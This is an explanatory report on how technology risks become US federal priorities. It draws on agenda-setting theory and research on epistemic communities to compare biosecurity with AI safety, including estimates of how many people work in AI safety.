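# How emerging technology risks win federal policy attention: expert community size, access and agenda-setting

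## What it means for a risk to become a federal priority

Agenda-setting is the process by which a government comes to work on some problems and not others. Political scientists have studied it in the United States since the 1960s, mostly in fields such as health, transport, crime and energy. Attention to the risks of emerging technologies is harder to explain, because officials have to decide whether to spend money on a harm that may not have happened yet. They have funded defences against some dangers years in advance, acted on others only after a disaster, and done little about the rest.

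A federal priority is a problem to which the federal government gives lasting money, staff, law or presidential time. A mention in a presidential speech is not enough, because it takes almost no effort and many dangers receive one.

### Concern, attention, decision, commitment

People use "priority" to mean several different things. One is public concern, meaning how many people worry about a problem and how much. The usual measure is opinion polls, especially the long-running Gallup question that asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Another is official attention. The political scientist John Kingdon used "agenda" for the list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Congressional hearings and speeches are signs that a problem is on that list. Kingdon used "decision agenda" for the shorter list of matters on which officials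 are about to decide. Signs that a problem has reached this list include a bill close to a vote or a draft executive order.

Lasting commitment shows up in budgets and permanent offices, but both can be misread. Congress authorises programmes in one kind of law and appropriates the money in another, so a statute can set up a programme that never receives much funding, and an office can formally exist while its staff shrinks.

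The federal role in crime policy was modest until the late 1960s. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) tracked press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. They found that all three rose together as riots spread through American cities, but they decline to say which came first, since each fed the others. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968. Federal spending on crime also rose, and by 1972 it was double its 1969 level after inflation. The three measures then diverged again.

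More often, a risk reaches some levels of priority but not others, partly because some take more effort to reach. A committee chair can hold a hearing next month, while a new law needs the approval of both chambers and, usually, the president. In the second of the 2006 essays, Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared the public's priorities with what different federal institutions produced. They expected the two to match less closely where "institutional friction", the effort it takes to get a decision through an institution, was higher, and friction did account for most of the pattern they found.

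News coverage also has only a partial effect. Wolfe's earlier work on how bills become law, described in *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013), found that coverage influenced how quickly a bill passed but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Schiff (2024), as summarised in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), found that public discussion of AI on social media shaped what Congress attended to when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics, although lawmakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing at the time. A poll in which most respondents fear a technology is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about what Congress will do.

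Scholars have only recently treated getting from attention to decision as a separate step. Herweg and colleagues, in a 2015 revision of Kingdon's theory that Signé also reviews, distinguish an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a "decision window", in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether it is adopted. Øvald (2024) thinks the agenda window usually produces a promise to do something rather than a proposal.

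Government commitment to an issue can also outlast the concern that produced it. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) reviews studies in which government reorganisations cluster in periods of high public attention and the new organisations continue after the public loses interest. As a cautionary example, it describes how enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1940s led officials to back the industry and defer to its experts. The costs became plain only about twenty years later, when the policy was hard to reverse. A permanent office is therefore good evidence that someone once cared a great deal about an issue, but weaker evidence that anyone powerful still does.

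### Who puts a risk on the agenda

The president proposes a budget each year, signs executive orders and chooses agency heads. White House staff in the National Security Council, the budget office and the science office largely decide which warnings reach the president and in what form. Agencies write rules, request funds and run existing programmes. In Congress, committee chairs decide the subjects of hearings and which bills advance, the chairs of the appropriations subcommittees have much influence over spending, and party leaders control most of what reaches the floor. Even when one of these people takes up a risk, the next may not act on it.

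Federal decision-makers are short of time. Baumgartner and Jones use a distinction between parallel and serial processing that they took from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. Government handles thousands of issues in parallel, each within a small group of agency officials, committee staff, interest groups and researchers. The president and Congress as a whole work serially, on one or a few issues at a time. Cairney writes that when decision-makers focus on one issue, they have to ignore 99 others.

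A risk can become a higher federal priority in two ways. Funding for it can grow by a few per cent a year within a specialist circle, with little outside attention, or the issue can reach the president and congressional leadership, the level at which large changes happen. A new technology risk often lacks the first route because no agency has a programme for it yet, so sympathetic officials have no budget line to increase.

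### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is still the usual starting point for explaining how an issue gets government attention. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which originally described universities. In a garbage-can organisation, problems, solutions and people looking for something to decide exist separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon saw the federal government similarly, as three streams that run mostly independently.

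In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix, even if it hasn't got worse. Baumgartner and Jones argue that poverty became a federal concern in the 1960s because people came to see it as something government could remedy rather than as private misfortune. A sudden change in a statistic, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden, harmful event such as an accident or an attack) can prompt this shift.

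In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, agency analysts, congressional staff and advocates make proposals, criticize each other's and recombine the parts, in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Proposals survive if they look workable, fit the values of the people who would have to adopt them, and do not cost too much. Getting colleagues used to an unfamiliar idea, which Kingdon called "softening up", can take years.

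The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. Its timing doesn't depend on whether policy proposals are ready, so a new administration may be eager to act on something for which nobody has a plan.

A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream, such as a disaster or an election, gives officials a reason to act. If a proposal is ready, a policy entrepreneur (a person who invests time and reputation in getting a problem or proposal adopted) can present it as the answer. Attention moves to another problem in less time than it takes to draft a workable plan, so the plan generally has to exist before anyone asks for it. Many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

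Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. Skill helps them ride it, but they can't create it. Khanal and colleagues (2025), also discussed in Signé's review, doubt that this holds for the largest technology companies. They call these firms "super policy entrepreneurs" that can promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research without waiting for a policy window. If they are right, Kingdon's model, which was based on an earlier period and other industries, doesn't adequately account for these companies' role in AI policy.

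Kingdon's evidence came mainly from interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. Others have since applied the framework far more widely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, 334 of which set out to apply it. These counts don't show that the evidence supports the framework. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, read 41 applications, most of them from a list that a leading specialist had compiled to show the approach at its best. They judged that only a few engaged seriously with wider policy theory and that some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Other reviewers have complained that scholars use his terms but define them differently.

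These complaints reflect a worry that the theory cannot be tested. If analysts infer from every new law that a window was open, and from every failure that it was shut, no case can count against the theory. To address this, Cairney and Zahariadis proposed signs that analysts can check independently of the outcome, such as a jump in a social indicator, a proposal's cost, or the strength of organised opposition. These signs help, but analysts still cannot use the theory to predict when a window will open or which of several waiting proposals will get through it.

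### Long stillness, then abrupt change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change from one year to the next, but a few change enormously. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they remark that Congress did not create Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, "in a wave of incrementalism" in 1965.

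Baumgartner and Jones explain the quiet periods by the policy monopoly, a small group that controls a field and justifies its control with a widely accepted image of the field. American nuclear power had one after the Second World War. The image was cheap electricity and technical progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a few congressional committees handled the details. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety and used public licensing hearings to press them. By the 1970s critical press articles had begun to outnumber favourable ones, more congressional committees had taken an interest, mostly hostile, and the monopoly collapsed. Baumgartner and Jones call this process positive feedback, in which each newcomer makes it easier for the next to join, whereas the monopoly had previously kept each challenge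 from growing.

Besides such histories, researchers have budget statistics, which are harder to dispute. They plot the yearly percentage change in every category of a government's budget over decades. The plot shows a tall spike of tiny changes near zero, with fewer moderate changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would have. If officials adjusted spending smoothly to many separate pressures, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Statisticians measure this shape by its kurtosis. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) established the pattern in many Western democracies, whatever their type of political system. Baumgartner (2009) found that, within each country, kurtosis is higher in institutions where decisions take more effort. That fits the idea of friction, in which pressure builds for longer before anything changes where action is hard.

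The statistics don't show which programme will jump next, or in what year. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the pattern to a sandpile onto which grains fall steadily. Most slides are small, but a few are enormous, and those don't need an enormous cause. The importance of jumps can also be overrated. Congress created Medicare all at once, but the programme's inflation-adjusted spending then grew fairly steadily, from about $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion dollars in 2014. A risk could also become a priority gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happened.

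The two theories are compatible in most respects, but they give experts different roles. For Kingdon, specialists hold a stock of ready ideas, and their slow preparation makes quick action possible. Baumgartner and Jones think softening up matters less when an issue moves to people with no attachment to the existing policy, who may accept a radical change immediately. In their histories, established experts often form the monopoly that outsiders have to break. A large, settled expert community could therefore bring its risk to the top of the agenda or keep it off the agenda.

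### Biosecurity and AI safety

Biosecurity means preventing and preparing for outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. Biodefense, the part of biosecurity that defends against biological attack, is often funded as national security. Biosecurity specialists include microbiologists, physicians, epidemiologists, arms-control specialists and intelligence analysts. The federal government has employed some of them for generations, including in the US offensive biological weapons programme that President Nixon ended in 1969. Ordinary epidemics also regularly give the field real events to learn from. Several federal departments share responsibility for biosecurity, including Health and Human Services, Defense, Agriculture and Homeland Security.

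AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through misuse or through systems that escape human control. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The field is far younger, and its researchers come from computer science, philosophy and policy analysis. Many work for the companies that build the models, so they know things that few officials do, but their employers have a stake in their conclusions. Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and they have no past catastrophe from which to estimate the odds. The two fields overlap where an AI system might help someone make a pathogen.

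### The claim under test

One explanation for why Washington acts on some technology risks and not others is the influence of expert communities. An expert community is a network of people with recognised knowledge of a risk who share a view of its causes and want policy to respond. Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, called this an "epistemic community". A community matures as it gains shared terms, training routes, institutions, ready proposals and people with government experience. Access means regular opportunities to inform or persuade decision-makers, including by working for them. The explanation rests on four premises, each of which could be false.

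1. Larger communities get more federal attention. It would count against this if a few dozen specialists won a big programme, or if thousands worked for years on a risk that officials ignored. The order of events matters as well. Where the specialists arrived after the money, the size of the community is a result of the priority and cannot explain it.
2. At a given size, more mature communities get more. The damaging case would be a field with draft laws, training programmes and former officials that loses out, in money and staff, to a field with none of these.
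3. Access turns knowledge into priority. Experts who brief White House staff and committee chairs for years, and come away with no budget, office or law, would be evidence against this. So would a programme that officials built without consulting specialists. A less obvious failure is that officials may invite only the experts who agree with them, in which case access follows from a decision they have already made.
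4. Crises open the way. A lasting commitment that came before any disaster would count against this, and so would a disaster after which hearings and budgets stayed where they were. If attention leaps and then falls back with no new money, staff or law behind it, the premise is true of the agenda and false of priority.

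## What makes an expert community mature

A head count is a poor guide to whether officials will listen to a group of experts. The members may disagree about what causes the problem, or agree and have no plan to offer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, set out what makes a network of experts an epistemic community. Its members have an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They can come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

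- values, which give them a reason to act on the problem;
- causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and therefore of which measures would reduce it;
- tests of validity, the standards by which they judge whether a claim counts as knowledge;
- a common policy aim, to which they apply their skills because they think people will be better off for it.

Haas argues that such groups gain influence because officials face uncertainty. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem can't predict what each option would do, and raw data won't help much unless someone interprets it. When scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer, for example, officials needed to know how the damage happened and what a ban on the chemicals would change. Uncertainty also weakens the usual political incentives, because leaders can't tell who their allies will be or which position will keep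 them in office. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until there is a crisis, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect. If specialists then take posts inside agencies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

Haas acknowledged that officials may have other reasons for taking advice. Some contributors to the special issue expected officials to defer to whoever was technically credible, while others expected them to defer only to advice that served goals they already had. An official can also use experts to justify a decision and blame them if it goes wrong. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had at most a slight and temporary influence, and politics tended to settle the matter where experts split into factions.

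### Interest groups, professions and coalitions

In one of the 1992 case studies, on the management of whaling, the epistemic community was the cetologists, scientists who study whales, and the managers of the whaling industry were an interest group. According to Haas, if new evidence undermined their beliefs, the cetologists would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. That is a demanding standard, and experts' advice can also depend on their politics. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011), a review of research on Haas's idea, cites a survey of nuclear scientists in Europe and the United States whose policy preferences varied with their left–right values and their country.

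An epistemic community is narrower than a profession because its members share a political aim as well as training and methods. Economists as a whole have no such shared aim, but the followers of John Maynard Keynes did. British and American Keynesians persuaded their governments to adopt many of their goals in the Bretton Woods negotiations on the postwar monetary system. However, Haas concluded from this case that experts could agree only on matters well away from the main political disputes.

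An advocacy coalition is a political alliance that can include experts. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the concept in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework*, by Weible and Nohrstedt, defines one as people who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate their behaviour. Members can be officials, company staff, scientists or journalists. They use technical information to argue with opponents and rally supporters, and the framework's hypothesis is that they will give up minor positions before they admit a weakness in their core beliefs. In the campaign for tobacco control, for example, researchers and activists worked together on the view that the industry was spreading disease, and they excluded anyone who had contact with the industry (Shiffman 2017, *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face*).

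An epistemic community often works inside a coalition. James Sebenius argued in the 1992 special issue that experts get their way by bargaining and recruiting allies, much as other political actors do.

### Cohesion as the source of influence

Haas defined an epistemic community partly by its shared beliefs, so a group either is one or isn't. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, treats cohesion as a matter of degree and proposes that more cohesive communities have more influence. Cross attributes cohesion to professionalism, and would judge a community's professionalism by how rigorously it selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A community doesn't have to do well on all four. Its members don't have to be scientists either, since diplomats,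 judges and military officers can also have expert knowledge that others recognise.

Cross's examples come largely from the European Union. Ambassadors to the EU receive instructions from their capitals, but they habitually seek agreement and often try to persuade their own governments to compromise. When senior EU military officials receive instructions that would break an existing consensus, they sometimes stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. In an older example, scientists argued for years over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Once they agreed, in the 1890s, governments were able to adopt international sanitary rules.

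Cross puts less weight on uncertainty than Haas does. Officials are uncertain about most things most of the time, so uncertainty can't explain why experts succeed on one occasion and fail on another. A crisis may get experts a hearing but not the policy they want, and they may need to have already built a reputation to be heard.

David Toke and Ronald Krebs object that researchers too easily assume that experts can reach decision-makers. Cross replies that many epistemic communities work inside government. The EU ambassadors she studies do, but they also have formal authority to negotiate. A group of university researchers could be just as cohesive and still lack access to decision-makers.

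The larger difficulty is that the idea has rarely been tested. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's 1992 essay, but very few identified a community by the four shared elements. Most used the term "epistemic community" loosely, for any group of experts who give advice. Dunlop's own case studies, on growth hormones in cattle and a hormone that raises milk production, describe rival communities in Europe and the United States that read the same evidence differently. Cohesion within each community did not settle the dispute between them, and officials on each side could cite experts who supported the policy they preferred.

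### Why some health problems win priority

Research on global health comes closer to a systematic comparison. Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, asked why some health problems attract substantial resources while others that kill as many people do not. They counted a problem as a priority only if leaders showed sustained concern, adopted policies and provided resources in proportion to its severity.

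Their framework has 11 factors in four categories. Actor power covers the cohesion of the people working on the issue, their leaders, their guiding institutions and their support from grassroots organisations. Ideas covers whether these people agree on the problem and its solution, and whether they describe the issue in a way that persuades those who control money. Political context covers policy windows and the field's international rules and institutions. Issue characteristics covers whether credible measurements exist, how severe the harm is, and whether there are cheap and effective remedies.

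Shiffman and Smith applied the framework to the Safe Motherhood Initiative, which international agencies launched in Nairobi in 1987 to halve maternal deaths, then about half a million a year, by 2000. Using 23 interviews and more than 70 documents, they traced a long dispute among advocates over whether to focus on emergency obstetric care, a skilled attendant at every birth, or prevention in the community. Nearly everyone they interviewed thought the political results were disappointing. But the campaign had trouble in all four categories of the framework, so this one case can't show how much the dispute mattered. They also noted that HIV/AIDS had great political support even though its experts and advocates were quarrelling. They concluded that no factor was necessary or sufficient.

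In the mid-2000s, leading maternal health advocates finally agreed on a common set of measures, and political support grew over the following years. The advocates helped attract an estimated $40 billion in commitments, not all of it new money, to a United Nations strategy for women's and children's health. Agreement came before political support grew, which is consistent with the idea that cohesion matters, but governments were also under pressure because they were behind on a UN development goal for maternal survival.

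Shiffman's 2017 comparison covers eight such networks, six of which form matched pairs (for example, those for tuberculosis and pneumonia). In each pair, the issue that received more attention had a similar or lower disease burden.

| Issue | Definition of the problem | Coalition | Governance | Global priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | relatively cohesive | broad | largely cohesive | strong |
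| Tobacco control | cohesive | relatively broad | largely cohesive | strong |
| Maternal mortality | cohesive | broad | cohesive | strong |
| Newborn mortality | cohesive, but not yet persuasive to many leaders | narrow, broadening | cohesive | moderate, growing |
| Pneumonia | contested | narrow, unstable | fragmented | moderate |
| Early childhood development | contested | broad, unstable | fragmented | moderate |
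| Surgery | contested, improving | narrow | fragmented, improving | weak, growing |
| Alcohol harm | contested | narrow | fragmented | weak |

Members of the newborn network agreed with one another and were well organised, but most were health specialists with few allies outside that field. They won only moderate support, so cohesion alone was apparently not enough. The researchers knew which issues had succeeded when they judged each network's cohesion, which may have made the successful networks look more united than they were.

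*The impact of internal characteristics on global health epistemic community effectiveness*, an American University dissertation, compares communities working on three issues that had all been neglected: global surgery, early childhood development and urban health. It draws on 76 interviews and 746 documents and uses process tracing, which reconstructs the sequence of events to identify causes. The issues faced some of the same external obstacles, since each needed several sectors to cooperate and lacked data showing that solutions would work, but attention to them developed differently. Early childhood development had won a place in World Bank and UNICEF programmes, for instance, while *Generating global political priority for urban health* (Shawar and Crane, 2017) found that the health of the urban poor still received little priority in most developing countries.

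The dissertation attributes much of the difference to three internal factors: how a community's members organised themselves to pursue their goals (governance), how far they agreed on the problem and the remedy (cohesion), and how they made their case to decision-makers (external positioning). Experts on early childhood, for example, disagreed about which years it covered, which made their case hard to explain to politicians. These factors explained the amount of attention only in combination with outside conditions. Leadership also mattered. Decision-makers came to the experts by several routes, not only after a crisis.

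None of this research is about Congress or the US budget, so a network that persuades the World Bank might still fail to persuade an appropriations subcommittee.

### Biosecurity and AI safety compared

Biosecurity is a much older field than AI safety, with an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in effect since 1975. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of AI safety to the mid-2010s. Early AI safety researchers drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

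Students can earn a master's degree or doctorate in biodefense, for example at George Mason University in Virginia, but ordinary biology courses teach much less about the subject. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a set of responses to a proposal for a new federal agency, a former FBI agent complains that students learn laboratory techniques but rarely the history of how governments and institutions have misused biology. AI safety has relied more on informal routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building this community outside universities, researchers escaped academia's faults but perhaps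 lost some of its strengths.

On Cross's measures, AI safety is weak in formal selection and training but strong in common culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises Ahmed and colleagues' findings, mentions close networks, shared jargon and the danger that members will all make the same mistakes. A young community can be cohesive, but outsiders may still not recognise its expertise.

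The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has been a standing federal advisory board since 2004. It wrote criteria for identifying "dual use research of concern" and guidelines for overseeing it. The term means legitimate research that someone could readily misuse to cause harm. Congress also chartered a temporary commission on biotechnology, which reported in April 2025. AI safety has no federal advisory board that old. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021, was temporary and focused on military and economic competition. The nearest equivalents are the national AI safety institutes, which test models.

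Biosecurity has had decades in which people could move between laboratories, agencies and advisory bodies. For example, two of the five contributors to the 2026 biosecurity forum had worked for the FBI or the biotechnology commission. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, describes members of the AI safety community as spread across industry, academia and policy organisations. AI safety is so new that few of them can have had long careers working on it in government.

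Neither field has fully settled its terms. Biosecurity has official definitions, but people dispute them. "Gain-of-function" research alters an organism to enhance its biological function, and the term now often signals a political position on the research. In AI, people disagree about what the field includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the field's purpose is to prevent harm from AI, then work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to it, yet many AI safety researchers treat this work as marginal. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) treats the shift in names from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety as a sign that the discipline has not consolidated. But these names may not have simply replaced one another, since AI ethics and AI safety developed at the same time and often in opposition.

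Both fields have proposals ready, though at different stages. David Gillum, the biosafety specialist whose article prompted the forum, wants a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency to oversee risky research, and a former adviser to the biotechnology commission says the idea matches one of its recommendations. Another contributor points out that the government set up the 2004 advisory board to do much of what Gillum wants. Biosecurity has therefore had a workable idea for over twenty years, but it has not produced a strong institution. AI safety's most developed proposals are model testing and reporting requirements for developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists points of agreement among AI researchers in many countries and recommends that policymakers seek better reporting by developers. It is mainly a research agenda, and a congressional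 committee would have to turn it into law.

### What the experts disagree about

In biosecurity, people with backgrounds in public health and in defence or law enforcement often have different dangers in mind, so a security official may see a possible weapon in an experiment that a public health researcher regards as preparation for the next outbreak. The former FBI agent stresses intent, because under federal criminal law, working with dangerous biological material is an offence when it has no peaceful purpose. A bioethicist in the same forum, who has studied staff in high-containment laboratories, describes them as motivated by pandemic preparedness and their colleagues' safety, and warns that heavy restrictions on gain-of-function research could leave the country less prepared.

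The two outlooks also lead to different spending. Franz and Alexanian collected anonymous views from 14 biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks catastrophic pandemics among the world's most pressing problems. One expert dismissed gradual improvements such as hiring more doctors and wanted measures that would cut deaths from billions to under a billion. Another thought that the systems for small outbreaks will also have to handle a huge one, so most money should go to measures that serve both. A third said governments rarely pay for defences against extreme events unless those defences also bring regular benefits that officials can report.

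They disagreed just as much about how likely the extreme scenarios are. One thought that a small, determined group could already make and deliver some biological weapons, and that the need for hands-on skill had never been as great a barrier as people believed. Another argued that states with large programmes had struggled and terrorists had mostly failed. A third dismissed the fear that ChatGPT would enable people to make weapons, since instructions are a small part of the work, but that judgement concerned much weaker models than those of 2026. Franz and Alexanian invited criticism by asking about mistakes and misconceptions, and answers from 14 hand-picked people can't show how common each view is.

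Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 9,182 pairs in all, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them, compared with 37% for arguments about AI's effects on jobs. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and much less in their values. For example, Yann LeCun, a leading optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a leading pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects gradual progress, with time to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine and that people would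 get no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and some of these people would reject the label "AI safety". Still, the result is relevant to Haas's definition, which includes shared causal beliefs. AI experts as a whole lack such beliefs. The AI safety community comes closer to having them, as the Keynesians did among economists. Officials who consult a wider range of AI experts will hear them contradict one another.

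AI safety researchers disagree with AI ethics researchers, who give more weight to harms that AI systems already cause. *Studying People to Study AI* cites four ways the two camps deal with each other: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, working separately in peace, and trying to bridge the gap. The disagreement is partly about which harms deserve attention first, so better forecasts would not end it.

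In both biosecurity and AI, experts disagree about how much effort should go to the worst case, and the evidence on that case is thin. Biosecurity has an advantage because disease surveillance and laboratories are useful whichever side is right. Some AI measures are also useful either way. Incident reporting, for example, would help produce evidence on the disputed forecasts.

### Does maturity come first?

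Governments created or paid for several of these marks of maturity. The US government set up the biosecurity advisory board in 2004, after specialists had campaigned over bioterrorism in the 1990s and after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board therefore cannot explain funding that Congress approved before 2004. Governments sometimes assemble the experts too. The US government originally selected the American arms control specialists who, according to one of the 1992 studies, influenced the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

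AI safety followed a similar sequence. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, when national institutes and research agencies in several countries began to fund it. The number of new organisations reached a record in 2024, so many of the field's organisations were founded after governments took an interest. The community persuaded several governments to create institutes while it still had no settled name and few degree programmes, which counts against the idea that a field must be mature before officials act.

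Some parts of maturity may matter more than others, though. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) reports a discussion among researchers who credited AI safety's success to its fit with what policymakers already wanted. The community offered tests with numerical results, as well as practical steps that officials could build into existing procedures. If this is right, a ready proposal made up for the lack of a long history, and officials may have chosen these experts partly because the proposals suited what officials wanted.

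Expert communities probably both shape their issues and are shaped by them. *The process of prioritization of non-communicable diseases*, which applies Shiffman and Smith's framework to chronic illness, found that the people working on an issue shaped the ideas about it, and that those ideas in turn shaped who took part. The American University dissertation describes a longer cycle, in which experts changed how people saw their issue, which changed the politics around it and, in turn, the experts themselves. Maturity, like size, can explain a political commitment only if it came first. Maternal health meets this condition reasonably well. The commitment to AI safety is harder to date because a government can open an institute in a few months and cut its budget the next year.

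## Does the number of experts matter?

Testing whether larger expert communities get more federal attention requires a count of the experts and a record of what the government did. Several people have tried to count AI safety workers, but their estimates differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting AI safety workers

The usual estimates of the AI safety field's size come from Stephen McAleese, who publishes them on web forums that AI safety researchers read. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 400 people working full-time, with 300 on technical research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one.

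McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 70 technical ones and nearly 50 others. For each, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of staff. Some guesses were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 on the list, while someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

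The 2025 total is nearly three times the 2022 total, partly because McAleese found organisations he had missed before, so comparing the two overstates the field's growth. About 290 of the non-technical workers on the 2025 list are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100 people. Some of those organisations have grown since, but not by enough to explain the whole difference.

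The series that McAleese rebuilt from the 2025 list, which goes back to 2010, is safer to use for growth rates. It shows technical staff growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by roughly 30%. It is also flawed, because it gives each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it started. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in it, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. If the early numbers are too high, the field has grown faster than these rates suggest.

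The list includes some university groups and government bodies, but it leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label, most officials, and company employees who work on safety only part of the time or outside the designated teams. The largest omission may be company staff. McAleese counts 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of safety staff at the leading companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's figures as about 200 at OpenAI, and about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat complains that the count never defines safety work, so a looser definition may explain some of the difference between the two OpenAI figures.

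80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, thinks the total is a few thousand. Its article *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* argues that McAleese's 1,100 misses people whose employers don't brand themselves as working on AI safety. The organisation's own figure covers a wider set of dangers, and its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* adds that not all of these people focus on AI that might try to gain power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organisations, that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. 80,000 Hours' upward revision is a little more believable because the organisation encourages people to enter the field on the grounds that so few work in it, so a low number would help its case.

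Nobody seems to have published a field-wide count for 2026. If McAleese's growth rates held for another year, his total would now be about 1,400. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has a better method. It trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs in US job postings up to February 2026, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people do that work. A similar study of AI safety could find people whose employers are missing from existing lists.

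### Why biosecurity has no census

Biosecurity has no equivalent of McAleese's list, and making one would be hard. Most AI safety organisations are small, new and easy to identify from their websites. A biosecurity list would have to cover parts of the Defense Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, national laboratories, vaccine companies, state health departments and veterinary services. Many people in these places do relevant work only part of the time. An epidemiologist who tracks influenza might be among the first to notice an attack, but probably wouldn't call the job biosecurity. Some of the relevant intelligence work is also secret.

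Any substitute for a census would miss a lot. Counting people with biodefense degrees leaves out the many specialists who trained as microbiologists or physicians. Membership lists of biosafety associations cover laboratory safety officers better than arms-control experts, and a count of published authors omits officials who write only internal memos. Federal biodefense spending is a poor measure of the number of experts because it pays for vaccines and buildings as well as salaries. Biosecurity might be no bigger than AI safety on a narrow definition and could be many times bigger on a broad one, so a comparison of the two fields by size would depend mostly on the definitions used.

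### How numbers could help, and why they might not

McAleese counted about 500 non-technical AI safety workers worldwide, fewer than the 535 voting members of Congress. Many of them work far from Washington, including 75 at the British AI Security Institute and the European AI Office and another 80 at three research organisations based in Britain. If a third of the total worked in Washington, there would be about one for every three members of Congress, with nobody left for the White House, the agencies or the thousands of congressional staff.

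A larger expert community could more easily supply witnesses for committees and people who can explain a draft bill or check a figure for committee staff at short notice. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, point out that outside groups can offer officials research and staff time, and can spend months on a single issue. A larger field is also more likely to include one person who knows export controls and another who knows procurement rules, and to have recruits available when an agency is hiring.

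Officials may also find agreement among many experts harder to dismiss. But visible consensus doesn't require many full-time specialists. By 80,000 Hours' count, more than 1,000 AI scientists and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. McAleese counted 400 full-time specialists for the previous year, so most of the signatories must have come from outside the field.

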